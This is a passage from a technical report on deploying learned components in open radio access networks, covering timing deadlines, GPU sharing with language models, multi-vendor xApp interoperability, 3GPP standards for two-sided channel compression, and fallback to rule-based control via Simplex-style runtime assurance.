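On the idle computer, every route replied well within the deadline. On the live cell, the SCTP median was still 13 microseconds, but 0.35% of requests over SCTP and 0.69% of those over ZeroMQ were late. If the scheduler made one SCTP request in every 0.5 ms slot, seven replies a second would be late. The delays occur because the operating system has to wake the receiving process, and the base station's own work can delay the wake-up.

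The paper accompanies a release of the platform whose direct call did best, so its authors had an interest in the outcome. They have, however, published their test programs and raw data. The test cell had only three phones, and the authors expect worse results in a busier one.

A component can reply on time but use old data. In another test, the base station published radio samples every 0.5 ms to a program that paused for 5 ms at every eighth slot. With ZeroMQ's default settings, unread samples queued up until the median age of the data the program was using reached 982 ms, and the software reported no losses. When the program kept only the newest sample, its data stayed fresh, but 10,588 of 20,000 samples were lost without being counted. An inference timer would have missed both problems, so a deadline test should also record the age of the data used for each decision.

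### What a late decision does

A late scheduling decision is useless for the slot it was meant for. EdgeRIC limits the effect of lateness by never making the base station wait. At the start of each slot, the scheduler reads whatever weights have arrived, and if there are none, it uses its default rule. An occasional miss therefore loses the benefit of one learned decision.

A missed deadline does more harm if the scheduler waits for an answer. O'Shea and colleagues point out that by the time the scheduler turns to its conventional rule, it has already lost the time it spent waiting. A reply that takes 787 microseconds arrives after the slot has ended, and the dApp's next answer may be based on conditions one slot out of date. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) warns that a dApp can stall the cell if the framework around it has no deadline or isolation.

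Constant lateness does more harm than occasional lateness. Ko and colleagues ran the same scheduling rule in an emulator with two phones, once through EdgeRIC and once with an added delay of 30 ms to imitate a distant controller. Throughput was 50% higher without the delay. The delayed controller's allocations were based on radio conditions that had since changed.

Load balancing can tolerate longer delays. If an xApp that rebalances two cells every 500 ms is 50 ms late, a few phones stay on the busy cell slightly longer. The command is still worth carrying out, because the load on a cell rarely changes much in 50 ms. If the command is several seconds late, the neighbouring cell may have filled up. The phones would then move into congestion, and the next loop might send them back, with a brief interruption each time. Developers can prevent this by giving every command an expiry time, after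 which the base station ignores it.

### RAN Cortex against the budget

Barros estimates that RAN Cortex can find the five most similar cases in 1 to 5 ms when each embedding contains 128 numbers. This excludes the time needed to run the context encoder, for which he plans a lightweight neural network, and to send data to and from the memory. It also excludes the time the application takes to make its decision, now with five more cases as input.

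The median transport times in the sensing loop described earlier add up to 4.6 ms. With the same transport times, a 5 ms lookup would leave 0.4 ms of a 10 ms period for everything else, and a 1 ms lookup would leave 4.4 ms. For the slowest 6.6% of reports in that loop, no lookup would be fast enough. Barros's design target of a response in under 10 ms would allow the memory to take up nearly the whole period of the fastest xApps.

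The standard placement adds further delay, because it puts the memory with the controller for loops above 1 s, across the A1 interface from the xApps. Operators can put that controller in a regional data centre. If it is 300 km from the xApp, light takes about 3 ms to travel there and back through optical fibre, before any queueing or processing. Barros acknowledges that quick answers depend on keeping the memory close to the application, and estimates that a lookup in shared memory takes less than 1 ms. But putting the memory in the near-real-time controller departs from the standard placement, and the memory then competes with the xApps for processor time.

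The search may also slow down as the store grows. One million embeddings of 128 four-byte numbers occupy 512 MB, and a processor that reads 50 GB a second takes about 10 ms to read them all once. Barros therefore proposes approximate search, which examines only part of the store. It is much faster but sometimes misses the closest case.

A memory could still work for slower control. An xApp that rebalances load every half second would have time for both the trip over A1 and the search. Faster applications could follow the approach of O-RACES and retrieve cases in advance. For example, half an hour before a match, the memory could send the xApp a short list of cases from earlier evenings at the stadium, which the xApp would store locally and consult in microseconds. The list would help only if the evening developed like one of those cases.

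### Ways to bound the time

Developers can remove much of the variation in timing by compiling the model. Obiuwevwi and colleagues converted theirs to C code and built it into the xApp, so no separate machine-learning software had to start up, allocate memory or pass messages. But every new version of the model then requires a new build of the xApp, which the operator must test and install.

A neural network of fixed size helps because it performs the same number of operations for every input, whereas a language model takes longer to write longer answers. But the fixed size has to accommodate the busiest case. A scheduler built for 64 phones does the work of 64 even when only three are active, and it needs another rule for the sixty-fifth. A constant number of operations takes a constant time only if the processor's speed is constant.

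A learned component can miss nearly all its deadlines when it shares a processor core with other programs. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested this in a field with similarly strict deadlines, running a compiled neural network 1,000 times a second on one core. When four other programs shared the core, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving it real-time priority, so that the operating system always ran it first, solved the problem. A light load can also slow a component, because an underused core slows down to save power. Another model took 88.8 microseconds per run at 1,000 runs a second, but 228 microseconds at 400 runs a second. A laboratory should therefore test a component at the rate it will run in the network.

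Reserving a whole core for a dApp gives stronger protection, but the base station can no longer use that core. In O'Shea and colleagues' test, the shared-memory route stayed within 16.8 microseconds in 99.9% of cases because the dApp's core only checked for new requests. The researchers also cite a finding that a dApp framework needs about one core per dApp to sustain a 10 ms loop, so an operator who wants several dApps may need a bigger server at every site.

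The direct call is faster still and needs no reserved core, but the component then runs inside the base-station software with the same privileges. An equipment vendor can accept this more easily for its own code than for third-party code. Isolating the component from the base-station software adds some time. In *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026), a dApp's median loop took 106 microseconds directly on the server, 114 in a container and 149 in WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own area of memory. All three medians are well within 10 ms, but they don't show whether isolation also lengthens the slowest loops.

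*Taking 5G RAN Analytics and Control to a New Level* (Foukas, Radunovic and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's Janus, which loads small programs, called codelets, into base-station software while it runs. Microsoft says that verification tools check each codelet before loading, and that the system interrupts any codelet that exceeds its time budget. The company says the overhead is typically less than 1% of the base station's existing work.

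Both safeguards are necessary, because checking a program in advance can't fully predict how long it will take. *Chamelio* (2026), a system for running customers' code in cloud networks, finds the longest possible path through each program and rejects the program if that path has too many instructions. Its developers acknowledge that this count is only a rough guide to running time, since some instructions take longer than others. A time limit during execution stops programs that pass the check but run too long. This protects the radio, but an interrupted codelet has produced no decision, so the timeout must trigger a fallback.

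The restrictions that make a codelet checkable also limit what it can compute. In jBPF, a framework that runs verified codelets inside the base station, the verifier forbids calls to a graphics processor and limits loops. These rules easily accommodate a short decision tree but not a large neural network. O'Shea and colleagues found that calling a jBPF codelet with a small input took 1.54 microseconds, but getting an answer back took a median of 152 microseconds because the result had to wait in a queue that another thread emptied at intervals.

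### Sharing a processor with other AI work

Some operators and suppliers want to run base stations' signal processing on graphics processors (GPUs) and rent out the spare capacity for AI services. *Beaver* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that uplink processing for 20 cells used about 60% of a high-end GPU's computing throughput and less than 10% of its memory bandwidth. But the radio work has to finish on time, and in the paper's set-up each slot's uplink data had to be ready within 1.5 ms.

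Even when the radio and the language model had separate computing units on the GPU, the radio missed its deadline in 93% of slots with 13 cells and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two still shared memory, and a language model continuously reads its weights from memory while generating text. Yao and colleagues then altered the model's compiled code to pause it whenever the radio needed the memory most. Misses fell below 0.1%, and the language model kept 74% of its normal output.

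Even a 0.1% miss rate would mean two late slots a second. The researchers also replayed two recordings of mobile traffic for 30 seconds each and observed no misses. By the 3/*n* rule, 120,000 slots without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of up to one in 40,000, or 4,320 misses a day.

A learned controller need not cause this much interference. In the same study, a small neural network that forecasts traffic used 0.6 GB/s of memory bandwidth and caused no missed deadlines. Matrix multiplications typical of a language model used 3,648 GB/s, and the radio missed 99.98% of its deadlines. An operator should therefore check how much memory traffic a component generates as well as how many operations it performs.

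The radio's GPU needs change from slot to slot, but most GPUs can't be repartitioned that quickly. *Weaver* (2026) reports that repartitioning takes about 0.3 s with one common method and 7 s with another, during which the GPU can't serve its workloads. Beaver prepares several partitions in advance and switches between them in under 2 microseconds. *Eunoia* (2026) uses four small neural networks to predict how much of the GPU the radio will need, and the complete decision takes less than 27 microseconds on average. This predictor is another learned component on the radio's critical path, and if it underestimates the need, the radio may miss its deadline.

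A fixed division avoids that risk. In *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026), the GPU had separate hardware partitions for the radio and a language model. About 99.98% of the radio's data packets were on time, both when nobody was using the language model and when it had 20 simultaneous users. The drawback is idle hardware, because the language model can't use the radio's partition at night, when the cell is nearly empty.

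## Will the same component work on another vendor's equipment and with older phones?

An operator that buys base stations from two vendors would like to run the same xApp on both. That depends on which measurements each base station reports and which commands it carries out, and O-RAN's specifications leave vendors a good deal of choice about both. Phones can also be an obstacle, because some uses of learning put half of a model in the phone, and the phones in a cell come from many makers and many different years. A component that runs entirely inside the network can serve any phone.

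### What an xApp can see and do

When a base station connects to a near-real-time controller, the two exchange messages in a procedure called E2 setup. The base station lists the functions it supports and the service model for each.

Most xApps rely on two service models, KPM (key performance measurements) for reports and RC (RAN control) for commands. With KPM, the xApp selects measurements and a reporting interval, and the base station sends those measurements until the xApp cancels the subscription. With RC, the xApp can change how the base station treats a phone's traffic, limit the share of capacity one service receives, or order a handover. It can also ask the base station to acknowledge each command.

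A vendor can implement part of a service model and leave out the rest. Feraudo, Maxenti and colleagues (2026), in *xDevSM*, compared the support in OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, two widely used open-source base-station programs:

| Base-station software | KPM reports | Change traffic treatment | Limit a service's capacity | Order a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAirInterface, 2025 release | Yes | Partial | No | No |
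| OpenAirInterface, customised | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| srsRAN, 2025 release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An xApp that balances load by ordering handovers would work with srsRAN but not with the standard release of OpenAirInterface.

Partial support can do more harm than none. OpenAirInterface acknowledges a command to change how traffic is treated, but its scheduler doesn't apply the change. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenTwin* that every control handler in the release they tested reported success without changing anything. An xApp that learns from its own actions, or a memory module that stores them, would then record actions that never took place and learn that they have no effect. srsRAN's scheduler allocated exactly the share of capacity the researchers requested. They confirmed this by checking the scheduler itself, because an acknowledgement didn't show whether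 a change had been applied.

Access to data and controls in commercial equipment can depend on vendor policy as well as engineering. UKTIN's *PerceptRAN*, the closure report of a British project by Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh, says that established vendors often reserve full access for their own proprietary software. It adds that standard interfaces mostly offer coarse counters, which are too simple for many learned models.

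### Versions and optional fields

Two products can support the same function and still fail to decode each other's messages. *Interoperability Assessment of Fronthaul and E2 Interfaces for Multi-Vendor Open RAN Systems* (Mehran, Turyagyenda and Kaleshi, 2026) describes tests at SONIC Labs, a British centre that assembles networks from different vendors' products. In one network, the distributed and central units used version 1 of KPM, while another vendor's controller used version 2.02. The controller couldn't decode the first setup message.

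*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) reports that under version 1, the base station sent periodic reports with set groups of measurements. Under version 2, it lists the individual measurements available, and the controller subscribes to a selection. The SONIC Labs network connected only after both sides received new software.

Setup then succeeded, but the base station reported the wrong cell identity because its developers had hard-coded the value. After they fixed that, the controller requested reports on cell ffffffff0, a value hard-coded in its own software, when the real cell was 000d41f70. A wrong value like this can be nested several layers deep in an otherwise correct message. Mehran and colleagues conclude that passing one test case does not guarantee that two products work together.

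Developers who write a controller and a base station together tend to make one depend on the quirks of the other. To connect srsRAN to a controller that used a much older version of the E2 protocol, Zhang and colleagues first had to write a translation layer for four differences in how the versions encode messages. Their tests with srsRAN and with radio hardware then exposed seven defects, five of which could not have appeared in a single-vendor network.

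One piece of code relied on an optional field being present. When a base station omitted the field, the controller crashed and disconnected every base station. Other code relied on an optional field being absent, and xApps aborted when it was present. The specification lets a base station include or omit optional fields, so a compliant base station can still crash the controller. In another case, the two protocol versions encoded acknowledgement requests differently, so the base station carried out the command but the xApp received no confirmation.

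These defects leave traces, such as a crash or a missing reply, but a learned component can also go wrong when every message is valid.

### Counters that share a name

KPM specifies how a base station encodes a counter, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each vendor decides how to compute it. They compared OpenAirInterface with a network simulator that also reports through KPM. The two had only four downlink counters in common and used different units for two of them. Their model, built on the simulator, took 128 inputs, of which the four shared counters could supply 27.

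A difference in definition may be harder to spot than a difference in units. Many 5G cells use the same frequencies for uplink and downlink, in alternating time slots. Suppose three slots in every five carry downlink traffic. Vendor A calculates downlink load as a share of the capacity of the downlink slots, while vendor B calculates it as a share of the capacity of all slots. A cell using 80% of its downlink capacity then reports 80% on A's equipment and 0.8 × 3/5 = 48% on B's. Both are valid percentages in the correct field, so a check of the message format would find nothing wrong.

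An xApp trained on A's cells may have learned to move phones to neighbours with a reported load below 50%. On B's network, it would move them to a cell that is 80% full. It would also treat a completely full cell as moderately busy, because the reported load there never exceeds 60%. A memory module shared between the two networks would make the same mistake, because it would match B's busy cell with past cases from A's half-empty ones.

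Engineers who know about this difference can multiply B's figure by 5/3. A difference in reporting interval is harder to correct. Suppose a cell is full for 100 ms and then idle for 900 ms. If vendor A reports every 100 ms, one of its ten reports shows 100% and the other nine show 0%. If vendor B can report only once a second, its single report shows the average, 10%. An xApp can average A's reports to match B's, but it can't recover the burst from B's average. A model that relies on detecting short bursts therefore can't move from A's equipment to B's, even with retraining.

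### Porting an xApp, in 2023 and now

Developers met many of these problems as soon as they began to write xApps. *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (Hoffmann, Janji and colleagues, 2023) describes building four on the open platforms of the time. Moving an algorithm to a second controller took about as much integration work as the first deployment. If a base station lacked a measurement, the developers had to change the algorithm to use fewer or different inputs. One xApp chose the best antenna beam for each phone, but RC then had no command for moving a phone to another beam.

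Their simulations also show that xApps can perform worse when the same measurement is less precise. One xApp used timing advance, a rough measure of distance from the base station, to identify and block devices that flooded the network with connection requests. The resolution of timing advance depends on the cell's radio configuration. At the coarsest setting, the xApp turned away more than 60% of legitimate devices because they appeared to be at the same distance as an attacker, while at the finest settings it turned away almost none. The beam xApp had 4.19 times as many beam failures with ordinary GPS positions as with positions accurate to a centimetre.

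xDevSM takes over part of the porting work. It hides the encoding of KPM and RC messages behind simple function calls, so a developer can write the logic of an xApp once and run it with different base-station programs. It also includes an automated pipeline that installs a new version of the base-station software, connects real phones over the air and tries the xApps on it. So far it works with one open-source controller and supports one of KPM's five reporting styles and three RC commands. It can't supply functions that a base station lacks, so Feraudo and colleagues had to use the customised OpenAirInterface to compare the same capacity control on both programs.

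In one of their experiments, an xApp lowered a service's maximum share of capacity by five percentage points at a time until the service's throughput fell below a set limit. The same xApp, with the same amount of spectrum, stopped at 35% on OpenAirInterface and at 40% on srsRAN. The researchers put this down to differences in the two schedulers and in how finely each program reports its measurements.

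The xApp succeeded on both srsRAN and OpenAirInterface because it measured the result of each step. A learned component that predicts the right share in one step would lack this check. If it had learned on srsRAN that 40% is enough, it would leave the service above its limit on OpenAirInterface. Feraudo and colleagues tested only rule-based xApps, and this experiment used a single phone, so it doesn't show how well a trained model would transfer.

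PerceptRAN addresses the problem of vendor-defined counters by letting the xApp supply its own. The xApp loads codelets, the small verified programs that Microsoft developed for Janus, into the base station and defines the format of the data they send back. The same codelet should compute a counter the same way on any equipment, provided each vendor lets it attach at equivalent points in the software. UKTIN reports that Mavenir, a supplier of O-RAN equipment, has built support for codelets into its product, and that the project's E2 connection worked with two different controllers. Where a vendor has not added this support, a drop-in module that depends on codelets would still require a change to the existing equipment.

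### When the phone holds half of the model

A base station with many antennas aims its signal at a phone by giving each antenna a weight. The set of weights is called a precoder, and the best one depends on the radio channel, which the phone measures. In conventional feedback, the phone and the base station share a numbered table of precoders, called a codebook, and the phone sends the number of the best entry.

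Neural networks can describe the channel more efficiently. In a two-sided model, an encoder in the phone compresses the precoder into a short message, and a decoder in the base station reconstructs it. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports an over-the-air test on a radio with 256 antenna ports, in which compressed feedback achieved a 34.7% gain over the codebook. The phone's encoder was small, and the researchers did not tune it to the site.

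Such gains depend on a matching encoder and decoder. Suppose the best precoder for two antennas is *w* = (0.8, 0.6). One training run might produce a pair of networks that use a positive number in the message to mean that both weights have the same sign. Another run might produce a pair with the opposite convention. Each pair works on its own, but if the phone has the encoder from the first pair and the base station has the decoder from the second, the base station reconstructs *v* = (0.8, −0.6).

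3GPP's studies measure the match with the squared generalised cosine similarity, which for real numbers is:

(*v*·*w*)² / (|*v*|²|*w*|²)

It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Here it is (0.64 − 0.36)², or about 0.08. A phone with a single antenna would receive this same fraction of the best possible signal power, so the mismatch would reduce its signal power by about 92%.

Neither the phone nor the base station can measure the error directly, because only the phone has the original precoder and only the base station has the decoder. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, note that putting a copy of the decoder in the phone would solve this but would make the phone much more complex.

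A one-sided model avoids the matching problem because it sits entirely in the phone or entirely in the network. A phone can predict how its channel will change and report the prediction in a standard format. Some channel compression can work this way too. In *Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface* (2025), the phone only multiplies its measurements by a fixed random matrix. The base station makes a rough reconstruction with ordinary algebra, then refines it with a neural network, which the network vendor can retrain without changing the phones. But both sides must use the same matrix, and existing phones need new software and a standard that permits this kind of report before they can send it.

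### What 3GPP has settled

For Release 18 of its specifications, 3GPP studied learned models for channel feedback, beam management and positioning. The study described how a phone and a network could identify a model, activate it, monitor it and switch it off. It also distinguished three ways to train a two-sided model. In Type 1, one company trains both halves and transfers one of them to the other side. In Type 2, both sides train together, exchanging corrections at every step. In Type 3, each side trains its own half separately, using shared data. 3GPP later gave Type 2 a low priority and concentrated its follow-up work on Type 3.

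Release 19 turned part of the study into binding specifications. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) describes the result as mainly one-sided. It covers channel prediction, beam management and positioning, and 3GPP completed the core of the work in 2025. The specifications also include procedures for collecting data, monitoring performance and assessing whether a model is applicable under current conditions. A phone may correctly report that it can predict beams, yet its model may not be applicable in a cell whose antenna layout differs from the one it was trained on. Work on conformance tests for phones continues through 2026.

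The Release 19 study identified two feasible approaches for two-sided models. In one, called Direction I, 3GPP publishes a reference encoder, a reference decoder or both, with their parameters. A phone maker trains its own encoder against the fixed reference decoder, and a network vendor trains its own decoder against the reference encoder. The two products should work together even though neither company has seen the other's model.

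In Direction II, one side gives the other what it needs to train a compatible half of the model. This can be a dataset that pairs each precoder with its compressed message, or a set of precoders with the encoder's parameters. In 2025, a 3GPP working group endorsed text on sharing such datasets and parameters.

Release 20 is meant to turn this into a specification. The work began in June 2025 and runs through 2027. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) sets the objective as the simplest form of compression, which uses patterns across antennas and frequencies but not over time. The objective also includes a pairing procedure with an identifier, which the phone and the base station use, according to Huang and colleagues, to confirm that their halves come from the same reference model or dataset. The check would catch the mismatched signs in the example above, but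 a common origin doesn't guarantee that both companies trained their halves well. 3GPP is still discussing both directions, and has yet to settle which reference models to use, the format for exchanging datasets and how to monitor compressed feedback.

The same release includes 3GPP's first study of 6G radio, and the binding 6G specifications are due in Release 21. *The Emerging 3GPP 6G RAN Architecture* (2026) lists how to handle AI among the open questions, because training, inference and monitoring run at different speeds and may happen in different parts of the network.

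### Old and new phones in one cell

An operator can't replace its subscribers' phones, so phones with a new feature will share cells with phones that lack it for years. Backward compatibility means the older phones receive the same service as before. The base station must keep accepting codebook feedback from them while decoding neural feedback from the newer ones, often in the same slot. Researchers have seldom tested this. *Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G* (2026) points out that studies often assume every phone in the cell supports the new scheme. It calls for trials with both kinds of phone operating at once, covering everything from radio processing to the higher protocol layers.

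Such a trial has to measure the older phones separately, because an average for the whole cell can hide a loss. Suppose all phones start with the same throughput, and the new ones make up 30% of them. If the feature raises the new phones' throughput by 30% and doesn't affect the older ones, the cell gains 9%. If the older phones instead lose 5%, the cell still gains 5.5%.

The scheduler could cause a loss of this kind. Proportional-fair scheduling largely protects older phones, because better feedback raises both a new phone's current rate *r* and its average rate *R*, so the ratio *r*/*R* stays about the same. A learned scheduler trained to maximise total throughput lacks this protection and could serve new phones more often because each slot given to them carries more data.

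Older phones can also limit the savings that newer phones make possible. In beam prediction, the base station transmits test signals on only some of its beams, and a model predicts how well the phone would receive the rest. An older phone can choose only among the beams it has measured, unless the base station has a model that predicts the rest for it. If all phones rely on the same test signals, the base station has to keep transmitting them on every beam, and it saves nothing until the last of these older phones leaves the cell.

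Even a component that runs entirely in the network can perform differently with older and newer phones. A link adaptation model is compatible with every phone because it needs no new message from the phone. But phones differ in how accurately they report channel quality. If the training data came mostly from newer phones, the component may choose an encoding that is too dense for older ones, and more of their blocks will fail. An operator should therefore compare failure rates by phone model before and after switching the component on.

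The mix of older and newer phones will persist into 6G. *6G* (2026) notes that 3GPP has included spectrum sharing between 5G and 6G in the approved scope of its 6G study. A 6G base station may therefore have to share frequencies with 5G phones that lack even Release 19 features.

### A common reference or freedom for vendors

A standard reference model reduces the number of agreements companies need. If five phone chip makers and four network vendors arranged compatibility pair by pair, they would need 20 agreements, and an update by one company could disrupt several of them. With one reference model, all nine companies train and test against the same target.

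Huang and colleagues point out that a reference, though it frees vendors from pairwise deals, limits how far they can adapt their models to particular surroundings. Such adaptation is one of the main attractions of learning. A reference can also delay better designs, since vendors may have to wait for 3GPP to update it before they can use a new type of neural network. To reduce these problems, the researchers propose that 3GPP judge candidate references on robustness as well as performance and complexity. A robust reference decoder would work well with encoders of quite different designs, provided their makers had trained them against it.

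In *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface*, Lin (2026), who works for the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that 6G standards should define how equipment configures, validates, activates and monitors learned functions and returns to conventional operation. The standards would leave open the model's architecture, training method and weights. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (2026) describes a similar approach at 3GPP. 3GPP specifies the procedures around the models in detail, but not the models themselves, and expects interoperability to follow from the procedures.

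One-sided models can reasonably be expected to work with other vendors' equipment and older phones, because the message between phone and base station has a fixed meaning. Each company can improve its own model without consulting anyone. In two-sided compression, training determines what the message means. A procedure can detect that the two halves of the model don't match and return the phone to codebook feedback, but it can't make them match. For that, the companies also have to share a reference model or a dataset. Direction I still lets them design the models they ship, so a published reference model restricts them less than a mandatory model would.

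Direction II gives network vendors more freedom but may create more work for phone makers. If four vendors supply four different datasets, a phone maker must either train one encoder that suits all four or store several and select the right one in each cell. Every additional encoder takes up memory and needs its own tests. Direction II could be even harder on independent suppliers. A company that wanted to sell a replacement decoder for another vendor's base station could train it against a public reference under Direction I, but under Direction II it would need the vendor's dataset, which the vendor would have little reason to give a competitor.

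## What happens when control passes back to the rules?

A phone whose encoder doesn't match the base station's decoder can return to codebook feedback and keep working. Many other learned components can also fall back to simpler rules that engineers already trust. A fallback protects subscribers only if something triggers it in time and the rules can handle the state the network is in when they take over.

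### What triggers a fallback

Suppose an xApp moves phones from a busy cell to its neighbour twice a second. The simplest way to trigger a return to the rules is with a timer. If no command arrives by the deadline, the base station applies its ordinary load-balancing rule. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* describes a stricter version for fast loops inside the base station. The platform checks the deadline at three points and skips, discards or rolls back a late result, so the radio never uses it. It also has circuit breakers that cut off a faulty path. In a 9,000-call test, these checks took at most 3.6 microseconds in 99.9% of calls, even in the slowest configuration, and no call missed its deadline.

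A validity check examines the command itself. It might reject an order to move 80 phones off a cell that serves 60, or one that would overfill the neighbour. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes SHIELD-RIC, a system in which a language model proposes ways to repair a network fault and a fixed set of conditions filters every proposal before it takes effect. Such a check catches only the errors its designers anticipated. If a memory module recalls the wrong case but responds on time and suggests moving 15 phones, the command will pass both the timer and the check.

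A performance trigger compares results with a threshold, such as a maximum rate of dropped calls. It can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, but only after they have affected some subscribers. An operator's command is even slower, because a person has to notice or anticipate the problem. For example, an engineer might switch the xApp off on the morning of a marathon because its training data contains nothing similar.

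### Simplex: a trusted controller standing by

Engineers in other industries have worked on this problem since the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had demonstrated a better production process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The paper proposes the Simplex architecture, which runs a new controller alongside a trusted one. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

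Runtime assurance, which began with Simplex, combines an unverified controller, here the learned component, with a verified fallback and a monitor. Before the learned component's next action takes effect, the monitor predicts whether the fallback could still recover afterwards. If it could not, the fallback acts instead. Engineers then have to verify only the fallback and the monitor, which can both be small.

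Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

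Software can check whether a list is in order, but not whether a network command to move 15 phones was the right decision. Sha's solution for control systems is a monitor that accepts a command of unknown quality if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. His example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the older laws can keep it stable.

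Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. Connecting a dApp by direct call risks violating the first condition, because a memory error in the dApp could also corrupt the scheduler's default rule.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited audience members to change the control software and insert any bugs they liked, and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. A pendulum is an easy case because engineers can use physics to predict how fast it will fall. A network operator needs a comparable prediction for a cell whose load depends on thousands of people.

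### How early the switch has to come

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applies runtime assurance to the load on a group of cells. He measures how far each cell's load is from its target, on a scale where 1 means overload, and defines three ranges:

- The safe set contains every deviation up to 1.
- The recoverable set contains the deviations from which the fallback can return the cell to its target without overloading it.
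- The trigger set contains the deviations at which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

The trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, which must lie inside the safe set. Al-Eryani warns that engineers often confuse the safe and recoverable sets. A monitor that waits until the cell reaches the edge of the safe set may switch to the fallback too late for it to keep the cell safe.

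The following illustration uses invented numbers, apart from the growth rate, which matches one of his simulated networks. If nobody intervenes, a deviation *x* grows by 8% in each control step, for instance because load that one cell sheds lands on its neighbours. The controller then adds a change *u*:

next *x* = 1.08*x* + *u*

The fallback can reduce the deviation by at most 0.05 a step. The deviation shrinks only if this exceeds its growth of 0.08*x*, so it must be below 0.05/0.08 = 0.625. If the fallback takes over at a deviation of 0.7, the cell is not yet overloaded, but its load keeps rising and passes 1 after 21 steps. If it takes over at 0.6, it succeeds but needs 42 steps to bring the load back to its target.

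Switching also takes time. Suppose the learned controller makes the worst possible choice and pushes the load up by 0.03 a step, and 3 steps pass between the last reading within the trigger set and the fallback's first action. From 0.418, the deviation rises to 0.481, 0.550 and then 0.624, just inside the recoverable set. The trigger must therefore be at about 0.42. For a delay of *d* steps, the highest safe trigger is:

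[0.625 − 0.03(1.08^*d* − 1)/0.08] / 1.08^*d*

The table compares this with a learned controller that can push the load by only 0.01 a step.

| Delay before the fallback acts | Trigger if the controller can push by 0.03 | Trigger if it can push by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3 steps | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 5 steps | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 10 steps | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 13 steps | None is low enough | 0.15 |

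With a delay of 10 steps, the learned controller must hand control to the fallback once the load is 9% of the way from its target to overload, so it could run the cell only in quiet periods. With a delay of 13 steps, even a cell exactly on target could become unrecoverable before the fallback acted.

The operator can shorten the delay, limit how much the learned controller may change in one step, or strengthen the fallback. If the fallback could correct 0.08 per step, it could hold the load at the safe limit, and the recoverable set would be as large as the safe set. Al-Eryani requires that the fallback can make larger changes than the learned controller, since otherwise it can't undo the learned controller's changes.

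The calculation needs a firm upper limit on the delay. Sha and colleagues provide one for a version of Simplex in which three computers monitor each other. Once a violation is detectable, the group removes the offending controller within twice the longest sampling period, or 200 ms if the slowest computer samples every 100 ms. Al-Eryani adds that the guarantee depends on measurements that untrusted devices cannot distort.

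### Who can switch a model off in 5G

3GPP has procedures, which it calls lifecycle management, for putting learned models into service and taking them out. It defines activation as enabling a model to make predictions, and deactivation as disabling it. Switching replaces one available model with another, and fallback returns to a method without a model. Monitoring provides the evidence for all these decisions.

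Huang and colleagues divide the work between a fast loop in the base station and a slow one in the management system. The fast loop can activate a model, switch to another that is already available, or fall back temporarily. If the problem persists, the slow loop can retrain the model, validate it and supply a replacement.

The network makes the decisions even when the model runs in the phone. In that case, 3GPP has the base station start the monitoring and act on the results. When the model runs in the network, the base station alone monitors it and doesn't tell the phone its decisions.

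A phone may detect that its active model is no longer suitable, for example because the phone has moved into a cell with a different antenna layout. Under 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), a draft change to the 5G specifications, the phone reports the change instead of deactivating the model itself. The network should then deactivate the function or withdraw its configuration. This keeps the phone and the network in agreement about what the phone's reports mean, but the phone continues to use the unsuitable model until the network's command arrives.

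### The case for a faster command

Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, points out that 3GPP's plans for Releases 19 and 20 include switching and fallback but set no maximum time for either to take effect. He argues that once monitoring triggers these actions automatically, they form a control loop, and their delay matters as it does in any other.

Kumar tested this in a simulation of one cell whose behaviour changed just as a new controller took over. He trained 150 candidate controllers of widely varying quality and ran each 20 times under each of three strategies. A hard cutover installed the new controller and kept it. Threshold rollback returned to the old one when performance fell below a limit. Blending mixed the outputs of the two and reduced the new controller's share when the system appeared to be becoming less stable. He then delayed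 only the corrective commands and added up how far service fell short of its target over each run.

With no delay, the average shortfall was 47.02 for the hard cutover, 20.53 for threshold rollback and 7.57 for blending. A delay of five control steps raised the shortfall for threshold rollback to 46.29, which removed nearly all of its benefit. The shortfall for blending rose to 34.97 at five steps, 41.26 at ten and 44.38 at 40, which was only 5.6% lower than if the mistake were never corrected.

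The simulated steps have no length in milliseconds, so these results can't set a time limit for a real network. Kumar acknowledges this and doesn't claim that existing commands are too slow. The experiment shows that a fallback can choose the right action but achieve almost nothing because the action arrives late. The strategies also lose value at different rates with delay, so an operator needs to know how a fallback works to judge how much delay it can tolerate.

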